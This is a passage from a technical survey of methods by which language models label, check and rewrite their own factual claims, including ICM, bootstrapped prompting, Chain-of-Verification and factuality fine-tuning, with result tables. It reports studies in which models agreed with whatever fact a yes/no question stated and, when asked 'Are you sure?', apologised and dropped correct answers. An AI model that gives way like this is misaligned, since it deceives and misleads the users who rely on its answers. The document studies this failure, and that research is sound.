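1. The program gives random labels to a few statements, typically eight, and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another statement, with a strong preference for ones logically connected to those it has labelled, and adds the label that the model considers likeliest given all the others. It can also return to a statement and change its label.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program tries each consistent combination for the pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
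4. If the score U has risen, the program accepts the change. If U has fallen by d, the program accepts the change with probability exp(−d / T).

T, called the temperature, starts at 10 and falls as the search proceeds. At step n it is 10 / (1 + 0.99 × ln n), with a minimum of 0.01. The program must accept some changes that lower the score U, because every logarithm in the sum is negative, and so a new label lowers U unless it makes the other labels easier to guess or removes a contradiction. A label with a probability of 0.9 that leaves the others unaffected lowers U by 5.3. The program would accept it 59% of the time at the first step, but only 5% at step 100.

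The score has a loophole, because a set in which every label is "true" is very easy to guess. The ban on contradictions closes this loophole when the statements come in conflicting pairs. Without the ban, the search almost always gave every statement the same label on Alpaca, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. This kind of fit between labels is generally called *coherence*, and *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates both ICM and bootstrapping to it.

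### Results of ICM

Wen and colleagues compared Llama base models that learned from ICM's labels with Llama base models that learned from two other kinds of labels. The table shows their accuracy on test statements, in percent.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
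| Blog posts | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The reference labels are correct on every task except Alpaca, where each came from a single human annotator. ICM scored within about a point of the correct labels on the other three tasks and beat the annotators' labels on Alpaca. Unaided, the models scored close to chance on GSM8K and Alpaca and about 60% on TruthfulQA. People scored only about 60% on the blog posts, so the model's own labels there were much better than human labels would have been. The leak may have raised the TruthfulQA score, but probably not by much, since removing the consistency rule entirely made the result only moderately worse.

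In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues started with correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with these labels did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's. Random mistakes contradict any pattern the model might find, whereas ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task. In a claim bank, mistakes that agree with the other claims disrupt the model's performance less, but the model also won't recognize them as mistakes.

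Starting with entirely wrong labels instead of random ones lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, because ICM can go back and change them. But it couldn't find a standard that the model had no reason to consider. In a test with pairs of poems, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which was better, and ICM's labels were no more accurate than guessing.

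### Cost and reproduction

To evaluate one proposed label, the program has to recompute the probability of every label already in the set, and each of those needs its own run of the model. Labelling n statements therefore takes at least

1 + 2 + … + n ≈ n² / 2

runs. That is about 33,000 runs for 256 statements and 500,000 for 1,000. The true figures are higher, because the search needed between two and four steps per label on average. Bootstrapping needs one run per statement per round. Shrivastava and colleagues report that ICM took hours to label 256 statements with the 70-billion-parameter model on four H200 processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes, including the round with 128 examples. For larger jobs, Wen and colleagues devised a variant of ICM that replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning and labels statements in batches.

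Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code but did not reproduce the published results. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, before the program had finished 256 statements. On the blog posts, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. They had confirmed their settings with ICM's developers, and other researchers told them they had similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which the method is supposed to work without.

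A search that can lose nearly 30 points without visible sign is hard to rely on, but this doesn't quite refute ICM. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments, using three collections and four models, and found that it outperformed both the unaided base models and chatbots. The research groups behind ICM and bootstrapping overlap, and nobody has suggested that the original results were wrong.

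The failure also means that ICM and bootstrapping have not been compared on equal terms. The published ICM results used prompts that ended in a space. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so when a prompt already ends in a space, the model tends to continue with a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space at the end, it started to give a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved accuracy with few-shot prompts, but only bootstrapping was run without it.

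### Fine-tuning on the labels

Both groups also trained the model on its own labels. In the iterative version, the model labels 512 statements, the program fine-tunes it on those labels, and the updated model labels the next 512. With about 2,000 statements in total, the consistent variant closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels, compared with 62% to 96% for random few-shot labels.

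Results differed on larger collections. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled statements available, about 30,000. Correct labels for the larger sets raised accuracy by about ten more points. The model's own labels mostly brought no improvement, and in some runs accuracy collapsed to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data. Labelling everything once at the start, instead of relabelling during training, prevented the collapse, but the extra statements still didn't improve accuracy.

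Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a small training run mainly brings out what the model can already do, while a large one teaches it something new. If so, a model's own labels are good enough for a small run, but a large run would need labels containing knowledge the model lacks. The near-perfect recovery on small sets would then reflect how little those sets required of the labels. ICM might stall on larger sets too, but no one has tested this.

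### Labels that follow something other than truth

In all these collections, the statements differed most noticeably in truth or quality, and every statement had a correct label. Canavan and colleagues built collections without these advantages. They tested bootstrapped few-shot prompting instead of ICM because earlier results had shown similar accuracy with much less compute.

One test used GSM8K items, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a sentence to the prompt in which a professor gives an answer. The professor's answer matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most techniques fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing one solution's punctuation, for example by adding exclamation marks, usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two.

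Repetition could make this worse. Suppose the model's first labels are correct 60% of the time and agree with the professor 75% of the time (invented figures). Of the eight examples in the next prompt, an average of six will fit the rule "the professor is right", and fewer than five will be correct. If the model picks up the rule that best fits its examples, its next labels will follow the professor even more closely. Selecting labels by confidence doesn't help if the model's confidence comes from the professor's support.

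Banning contradictions doesn't help either, because the program can label whichever solution the professor supports as true and the other as false without any two labels conflicting. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar point about contrast-consistent search, a technique for finding truth in a model's activations by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite values. Any feature of the statements can satisfy that requirement, and in the paper's experiments the technique found whichever feature was most prominent.

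The PolitiFact test mentioned earlier used no artificial additions. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every technique sorted statements by slant, as it should. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every technique, including bootstrapped prompting, still sorted by slant, except one that combines many probes.

Bootstrapped prompting did better on comments from a news site. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, it was the only technique whose labels clearly matched explicitness better than toxicity, meaning rude or hateful content. The other techniques' labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. So bootstrapping doesn't always drift towards the most prominent feature, but there is no known way to predict when it will. These tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and a stronger model might be less likely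 to label by the wrong feature.

### Questions without a true answer

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a statement that the right to bear arms should be recognized as part of personal liberty. A good technique would give correct solutions very high scores and incorrect ones very low scores, and leave the opinions in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

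relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where Var(G) is the variance of the scores on the mathematics, and Var(X) is the variance when half the scores come from mathematics and half from politics. If all the opinions received the same middling score, the result would be close to 1. If the model treated both kinds of statement alike, it would be 0.5.

No technique without correct labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 0.6, even though some ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two kinds of statement have the same average score, a relative confidence below 0.6 means that the variance of the scores on the opinions was at least two thirds of the variance on the mathematics, so the scores were almost as confident on topics like gun rights as on arithmetic.

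Some techniques scored badly because they had learned to tell mathematics from politics, a side effect of mixing two very different collections. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematical solutions well but had a more serious problem, because it treated the opinions as ordinary factual questions. According to a summary of the work by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, it labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. A claim bank filled this way would store opinions alongside facts, and raising the threshold wouldn't separate them, because the opinions score about as high as the facts.

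## Writing factual text from the model's own checked claims

The statements in those labelling experiments came from ready-made collections. A user who asks for a biography supplies no such list, so the model has to produce the claims as well as judge them. It writes a draft, and a second prompt splits the draft into claims. Scoring and filtering work as before, but the program discards the draft along with the rejected claims. The model then writes a new draft with the bank in its prompt, and the next round starts by splitting that draft.

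If x is the request and d_t the draft in round t, the new draft is a sample from

d_(t+1) ~ P( · | x, B_(t+1))

A simpler procedure stops after filtering and joins the remaining claims, as the conformal filters described earlier do. This can only shorten a text, while rewriting can also fill a gap or replace a wrong date. However, any new claims introduced by rewriting remain unchecked until the next round.

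In this invented example, the filter passes three quarters of the true claims and one quarter of the false ones. The second draft keeps the 11 claims in the bank and adds eight, six of them true.

| Stage | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| After deletion | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| Second draft | 15 | 4 | 79% |
| After filtering the new claims | 13.5 | 2.5 | 84% |

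The second draft is slightly less accurate than the shortened first one, and its accuracy recovers only after the next filter. Suppose the bank did not improve the new claims, so that 60% of them were true, as in the first draft. The last row would then show 12.6 true claims and 2.8 false ones, or 82% true, which is still 3.6 more true claims than deletion left, at the same accuracy. A gain in coverage is therefore weak evidence that feeding claims back helps, since eight more claims from a separate draft would have produced the same gain.

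A doubtful claim can also be worth keeping in a vaguer form. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) prompts the model with one claim and a confidence from 0 to 100, and instructs it to remove or generalise uncertain details without adding anything. For example, "Slow-worms can live for 54 years" might become "Slow-worms can live for decades".

### Chain-of-Verification

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions that would test the draft, answer them, and then write a final version. They called this method Chain-of-Verification, or CoVe. In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When then asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it correctly answered Chicago, and the final list left her out.

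The researchers varied what the model could see while it answered the checking questions:

- In the *joint* version, one prompt produces both the questions and the answers, with the draft in view.
- In the *two-step* version, the model answers all the questions in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
- In the *factored* version, each question has its own prompt, so the answers can't influence each other either.
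- *Factor+revise* adds a prompt per question that compares the answer with the draft. The model then writes the final text from the facts that were consistent.

They used Llama 65B, a base model, and scored its biographies with an automatic fact-checker. The last two columns below are approximate because they come from multiplying averages.

| Version | Facts supported | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
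|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise removed about half of the unsupported facts and lost only about one in twenty of the supported ones. It is the version closest to the loop, but it sorts facts by consistency instead of probability and runs only once.

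Hiding the draft made the most difference on lists. When the model had to name people with a given profession from a given city, 17% of the names in its drafts were right. The joint version raised this to 29%, the two-step version to 36% and the factored version to 32%. On a harder set of lists, the draft scored 12%, the joint version 15%, and the two versions with a hidden draft 21% and 22%. Dhuliawala and colleagues say hiding the draft helps because models tend to repeat false statements already in the context. But some of the two-step version's gain may come from separating planning the questions from answering them.

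On biographies, hiding the draft from the model added only about three points, while the comparison step, which requires showing it the draft, added nearly eight. The draft seems to do harm when the model recalls a fact, but not when it compares two statements.

Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions. On the harder lists, the factored version reached 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the fact stated in a yes/no question, whether or not it was correct. P(True) is a yes/no question, so it may share this weakness. Sampling answers to an open question, as SeSE does, avoids showing the model the claim.

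CoVe can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. On very rare facts, it did worse than PerplexityAI, which searches for documents. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points to the same limit in specialised fields such as engineering.

### Merging claims from many samples

In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) compared deletion directly with writing a new text. Their method samples 50 answers to a question, treats each sentence as a claim and groups sentences with similar meanings. It drops the small groups, takes the longest sentence from each remaining group, and has the model combine these sentences into a new answer.

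The deletion condition used one of the 50 answers and removed the sentences that few of the others supported. Another condition used the single answer that agreed best with the rest. The test was ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several facts to answer fully. The score is the percentage of the expected short answers that appear in the text.

| Method | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
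| One answer | 37.1 | 28.7 |
| One answer after deletion | 36.2 | 28.5 |
| Best-supported single answer | 39.1 | 33.2 |
| Merged answer | 44.1 | 38.8 |

Merging raised this score by seven to ten points, while deletion could not raise it much because it only removes sentences. Choosing the groups by size, which reflects agreement among samples, worked almost as well as checking them against Wikipedia, which gave scores of 45.0 and 39.3.

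However, the merged answers were about twice as long as single ones, and the score doesn't penalise false claims, so it shows that coverage improved but not whether accuracy did. The method also has no feedback, because none of the 50 answers influences another. Mistakes in one answer therefore can't affect the others, but no answer can build on a good claim in another.

### Models that mark their own claims

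Two systems from 2026 have the model judge its claims as it works and write the answer from those it gives high confidence. CURE, Liu and Wang's system, whose training an earlier section described, drops every claim with a stated confidence below τ. Another prompt then has the model write a text from the remaining claims, with the confidence beside each claim. These steps make up a full round of the loop up to the second draft. But Liu and Wang measured accuracy on the list of claims, not on the finished text, so their results don't show whether the writing step adds errors.

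In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used web searches to label the steps of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then had GPT-5 rewrite the model's answers to keep only content from reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the share of supported claims rose from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 also checked its own rewrites, and classified 96% of them as containing nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer.

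Calibration-Aware Generation trains models to label their own steps and to answer based on those labels. Llama-3.1-8B's biography scores show what each part contributed. The score is an F1 that combines the accuracy of the claims with whether the text contains as many correct claims as expected.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Labels on the steps, original answers | 50.9 |
| No labels, rewritten answers | 55.7 |
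| Labels and rewritten answers | 61.1 |

Labelling the steps did little unless the model also learned to leave out the unreliable ones. The labels appear to control what it writes, since the answers grew longer when the researchers switched some labels from "unreliable" to "reliable". Across three Qwen models, answers became 56% to 63% shorter after training, yet the F1 scores rose.

Unlike the loop, this method keeps the rejected steps in the model's context while it writes. The CoVe results suggest that removing them might help further, but Luo and colleagues did not test that. Both systems depended on web searches during training, so neither shows what an unmodified model could do alone.

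### Stating knowledge before answering

A model can also write down relevant facts before it answers, instead of correcting a draft afterward. In generated knowledge prompting, the model writes short statements related to the question, which the program adds to the prompt. In recitation, the model first writes out a passage from memory. The slow-worm example at the start of this report works similarly, with an added filter.

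Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Self-Learning of LLMs*, tested such a prompt, without a filter, on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model first listed the concepts and facts that a question called for, then reasoned from them. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 52.8%, compared with 49.1% for answering directly and 51.4% for the best of seven other prompting methods. On Natural Questions, the benchmark closest to plain factual recall, accuracy rose from 24.0% to 29.9%. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, it fell from 45.9% to 44.4%.

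The full method, SKE-Learn, adds four rounds of training. In each round, the model reads a passage from Wikipedia, makes up a question about it, states the knowledge needed and reasons to an answer. A judge scores the knowledge and the reasoning from 0 to 10, and the model trains on items that score at least 8. GPT-4 is the judge in the first round. After that, the model judges its own output, but it checks the knowledge against the passage.

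| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six benchmarks | 52.8% | 54.4% | 55.7% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
| Natural Questions | 29.9% | 31.4% | 31.6% | 31.5% | 32.1% |

On Natural Questions, most of the gain came in the round that GPT-4 judged. After that round, GPT-4's ratings of the stated knowledge levelled off, while its ratings of the reasoning kept rising. The later rounds seem to have taught the model to use its knowledge better without making that knowledge more accurate. Accuracy rose when the researchers replaced the model's statements with ones from GPT-4 or a larger Llama, so the quality of the model's own statements was limiting its accuracy.

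### Asking the same model again

The loop prompts the same model many times, and careless repetition can make answers worse. *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (Krishna, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 correctly chose the answer that Canada is independent of the United Kingdom. The program then repeatedly prompted it to evaluate its facts and keep its answer if it found no errors. The model switched to saying that Canada is part of the United Kingdom, returned to the correct answer, and then chose another wrong one.

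Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju measured this in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024), using the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and again GPT-3.5. They prompted the model ten times per question and kept its earlier replies in the conversation. When the repeated prompt was "Are you sure?", accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45% after one repetition and stayed low. Nearly a third of the answers changed from right to wrong, and about an eighth changed from wrong to right. Calibration error rose from 0.17 to 0.30 as the model became more overconfident.

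The model began every reply to "Are you sure?" with an apology, as if the question implied a mistake. Krishna and colleagues therefore tried two prompts that did not imply a mistake.

| Repeated prompt | Replies with an apology | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 100% | about 70% | about 45% |
| The question again | 44% | 69.1% | 74.2% |
| The question, with a request for relevant facts | 0% | 68.7% | 73.7% |

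The last row is close to a claim bank without a filter, since the model writes each answer after all the facts it has listed so far. Accuracy rose by five points, but it rose by as much when the program only repeated the question, so the listed facts may have contributed nothing. Sampling independent answers and taking the most common one reached about 66%, so repeated sampling helped somewhat on this test.

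GPT-3.5 is old, and a current model may retract far fewer correct answers. But the 2026 study of chatbot conversations by Huang, Choshen and colleagues still found mistakes carrying over from a model's earlier replies. Using a neutral instruction and leaving old drafts out of the prompt are easy precautions to take in a loop.

### Training on filtered claims

One can also train the model to produce more good claims instead of putting them in the prompt. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several texts per request and split them into claims. They turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and had a base model answer it 20 times. A claim's score was the share of the 20 answers that matched the most common one, and a text's score was the average of its claims' scores. They then trained a model to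 prefer the higher-scoring text in each pair.

This score is flawed because it measures how much the sampled answers agree with each other, without comparing them with the claim. If all 20 samples are "cello", the claim "Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute" also gets a perfect score.

The training still worked. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer for Llama-2-7B, and includes a version trained on preferences from a Wikipedia-based checker for comparison.

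| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Preferences from confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Preferences from Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

Training on preferences based on the model's own confidence removed errors but added no correct facts. On biographies, the Wikipedia-based preferences removed about as many errors and also raised the number of correct facts by 40%. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) also builds its training preferences from agreement among samples, but it treats each sentence as a claim, which avoids the extra work of splitting sentences into smaller claims.

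Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, came closer to a filtered claim bank. They had a model write ten texts about each person or topic, split the texts into claims, and dropped those that a probe on the model's activations classed as false. Another model joined the remaining claims into new texts, which became the training data. They trained the probe on claims about different people and topics, labelled with the help of Wikipedia. The table shows how Mistral-7B then did on biographies of people not in the training data.

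| Training data | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, filtered against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The probe gave the best accuracy even though the data it selected contained more false claims than the data filtered against Wikipedia. Newman and colleagues suggest that training a model on unfamiliar claims, even true ones, makes it more likely to generate statements about things it hasn't learned. The methods ranked in the same order for all three models and all three subjects they tested, but the probe's lead over the Wikipedia filter ranged from almost zero to eight points.

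About half of the improvement in the table, 24 of 47 points, also appeared when the researchers kept claims at random. Training on shorter texts made the model write less and refuse more, which raises accuracy by itself. The model trained with the probe also gave fewer supported claims, about eight per biography compared with roughly 19 for the untrained model, and refused to write nearly three biographies in ten.

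### No test of the whole loop

Some systems come close, but no published experiment appears to have run the complete loop on free text with a current model, filtering claims by probability and feeding those that pass back to the model over several rounds.

| System | How it selects claims | Rounds of rewriting | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe, factor+revise | consistency with separate answers | one | none |
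| Merging 50 samples | agreement among samples | one | none |
| CURE | stated confidence | one | web search in training |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | reliability labels | one | web search in training |
| Repeated request for facts | no selection | ten prompts | none |

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a system that uses outside evidence to correct news summaries over repeated rounds. It extracts the claims in a summary, flags the unsupported ones, has a model change only the flagged words, and checks the result again. Most of the summaries that eventually passed needed only one or two rounds. A loop without outside evidence might also settle quickly, but agreement between the bank and the draft would show only that the model's answers had stopped changing.

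In a test of the whole loop, its output should have to beat both the first draft and an answer merged from independent samples with the same amount of computation, because merging already improves coverage without feedback. The test should also compare the loop with a version that fills the bank with randomly chosen claims, because random selection accounted for half of the gain in Newman and colleagues' biographies. It should report the number of true claims as well as the share of claims that are true, since a loop that wrote less each round could look more accurate while its texts became less informative.

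## Why a model can gain from claims it already holds

Every claim in a claim bank came from the model, so the bank gives the model no new information about the world. Yet the imaginary model in the slow-worm example corrected its answer, and real systems such as BeliefBank improved too. A perfectly consistent reasoner would gain almost nothing from reading its own claims, as a few lines of algebra show.

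### The limit for a coherent reasoner

A reasoner is *coherent* if its probabilities obey the laws of probability. Suppose it gives claim c a probability of p, and y is a possible answer to the next question. Since c is either true or false,

P(y) = p × P(y | c) + (1 − p) × P(y | not c)

Subtracting this from P(y | c) gives the effect of taking c for granted:

P(y | c) − P(y) = (1 − p) × [P(y | c) − P(y | not c)]

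The bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the probability of y can move by at most 1 − p, which is 0.05 when p = 0.95. Claims that pass a strict filter should therefore change the probability of y the least.

For several claims, p is the probability that all of them are true. The slow-worm prompt contained three claims whose chances of being false add up to 0.33, so the probability that all three are true is at least 0.67. A coherent reasoner's probability of "yes" would have changed by at most 0.33, but the model's rose by 0.50, from 0.35 to 0.85. Twenty claims at 0.95 with independent errors are all true only 36% of the time, which allows a shift of up to 0.64, so the bound is weak for a full bank.

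Even a permitted shift doesn't improve the estimate by the reasoner's own standards. Its best estimate is P(y), which already allows for the chance that c is false. A coherent reasoner also can't predict which way its opinion will move, because its current opinion should already include any predictable change. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It fits a line that predicts the change in a model's belief from its initial belief, and treats a positive slope as a sign of entrenchment. A loop that reliably raised a model's confidence in claims it was already confident about would fail this test.

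A shift larger than 1 − p can mean that the model's probabilities were inconsistent before the claim appeared. It can also mean that the sentence conveyed more than the truth of c, which is all the bound covers. A language model predicts text, so a sentence about lizards is also evidence about who wrote the page and why.

### How incoherent models are

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models against the equation above. Each item supplied records, such as a news source's past reports and whether they were correct. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability of an event, the probability of each hidden state behind it (for example, whether the source is careful), and the probability of the event given each state. The first probability should equal the one computed from the others.

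For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. The gap was largest for Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.37 in log-odds, or about nine points for a probability near 50%. Some of this was noise from the wording of the questions, but Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro also had substantial gaps that persisted after Potash rephrased the questions. Freedman and Toni concluded in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) that the models of the time could not represent beliefs coherently at all.

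Potash's items put all the relevant information in the prompt, so they test reasoning rather than recall of stored facts. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) provide the closest evidence on stored facts in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They used probes to sort statements into those a model believes, rejects or leaves undecided. They then estimated how probable each belief remained after the words "Given x", for every statement x that the model had not rejected. On city locations, the typical belief stayed above the model's threshold for 88% of these statements, compared with 74% for word definitions and 71% for medical facts.

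This doesn't prove incoherence, because an undecided x may legitimately shift a belief a long way. The estimates were rarely exactly coherent, but they usually needed only small adjustments to become so. Two beliefs with the same confidence could differ widely in stability, and the less stable ones usually moved more when someone challenged them in conversation. This result is more useful for a claim bank, because it means that scoring a claim on its own doesn't show how well it will hold up alongside the rest of the bank.

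### Recalling a related fact

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. A related fact in the prompt may then help the model recall it. On this account, the direct answer was poor because the model didn't use everything stored in its weights.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on simple factual questions, using models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off. They extracted the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash recalled while reasoning, removed any that restated the question or revealed an answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by whether at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right.

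One question was to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered Jitari Malla. With a list of the first nine kings in the prompt, it correctly answered Birendra. With meaningless filler of the same length in place of the list, it named the seventh king.

Filler sometimes helped, though. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on another, compared with 45.7%. The extra tokens seem to let the model do more computation before it answers, regardless of their content. Lists of facts helped more than filler of similar length, so content matters too. Without a filler control, researchers studying claim banks would attribute both effects to the claims.

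The same experiments give a rough idea of how much filtering could help. On the harder set, accuracy was 27.9% with ordinary reasoning, 30.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only reasoning that recalled some facts, and 31.3% when all the recalled facts also had to pass a check against web search. On the easier set, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. Even with an outside checker, requiring the facts to be correct added little more than one point on each set. The check kept or dropped whole stretches of reasoning, so removing individual false facts might work better.

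*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has stored from facts it never learned. In models trained to reason, thinking before answering recovered 40% to 65% of stored facts but only 5% to 15% of the others. Thinking also helped Gemini 3 Pro more with rare facts (20.1 percentage points) than with popular ones (11.3). This pattern fits well with the explanation that thinking helps a model recall what it has stored, and it implies that a claim bank should help most with rare facts the model has learned.

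### Ambiguous words and missing premises

A claim can also settle what the question means. A model might answer in tonnes when asked how much a crane weighs, but after reading "A crane is a wading bird" it would answer in kilograms. This change doesn't show that the model was incoherent, because its original probabilities were split between two readings of the question. The effect is hard to measure separately, because a sentence that fixes the meaning of a word usually also brings up facts about the thing it names.

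The claim can also serve as a premise. "A slow-worm is a lizard" and "lizards can shed their tails" together imply that a slow-worm can shed its tail. A model that answers in one word may not combine them unprompted, although a reasoner with unlimited time would.

The evidence that this improves answers is mixed. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, reasoning helped no more on multi-step questions than on simple ones, although there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison. Potash compared direct answers with answers computed from their parts in cases where the two disagreed strongly. The computed answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the direct answer had the smaller average error for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Using an intermediate claim can therefore make an answer worse if the model misjudges the claim.

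### Clearer tasks and more truthful texts

Claims might help even if they contain no information about the question. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, worked examples with random labels raised accuracy considerably because they made the task clear. A list of claims clarifies the task less, since it shows neither a question nor the form of an answer.

Another possibility is that true statements mark a text as truthful. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn to recognise groups of reliable and unreliable writers in their training text, and continue a passage in the style of whichever group seems to have written it. To test this, they trained a small assistant, Alpaca, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. According to human judges, the share of truthful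 answers rose from 31.7% to 58.0%. Training on false answers lowered it to 6.7%. Putting 20 true answers in the prompt, with no training, also helped substantially, but ten did not.

Some of that improvement may have come from quirks of TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false ones lowered it to 30.7%.

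A calculation with made-up numbers shows why false statements could have a larger effect than true ones. Suppose that, under a model's prior, 80% of texts are reliable, reliable texts get a fact right 95% of the time, and unreliable texts get it right 50% of the time.

| Statements so far | Chance that the text is reliable | Chance that the next fact is right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 86% |
| one true | 88% | 90% |
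| three true | 96% | 93% |
| one false | 29% | 63% |

True statements can only confirm what the model mostly assumed, so the last column cannot exceed 95%, but a single false statement is enough to overturn that assumption.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed how a network could learn to do this. They trained small networks on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. The networks first memorised the facts. Much later, they learned to detect whether the first statement was true, and to be less sure of the correct ending for the second one if it was not. If a share ρ of the pairs is true, detecting this saves the network

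H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second ending, assuming a large number of possible endings. The saving is one bit at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.08 at ρ = 0.99, but even that was enough for the networks to learn it.

Ravfogel and colleagues then asked Llama-3-8B to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. They also argue that falsehoods cluster in real text, because events that news articles present as not having happened appear together about twice as often as chance would predict. But a statement that an event did not happen can be true, so this figure does not measure how falsehoods cluster.

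Truthful text is probably not the main explanation, because true claims on other subjects don't seem to help. BeliefBank's claims about other animals and plants brought no significant gain. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put an unrelated true statement, such as "Paris is part of France", before a question such as which country Tokyo is in. Accuracy fell in five of six models, and in one base model from 57.0% to 7.6%.

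Context can nonetheless change what kind of answer a model gives. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 99.0% of factual questions correctly with no prior conversation and 11.8% in an "opposite day" context. A conversation about chakras mostly affected answers on that subject, lowering accuracy on chakra questions from 77.8% to zero but on general facts only to 95.0%.

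### How far models adopt claims from a prompt

All of these explanations require the claims to affect the model, and at the simplest level they always do. Liu and Chu found that a sentence in the prompt, whether true or false, becomes much more likely to reappear in the output, with the probability of each of its tokens rising about sevenfold on average. Switching off 2% to 4% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, roughly halved the effect on a logarithmic scale.

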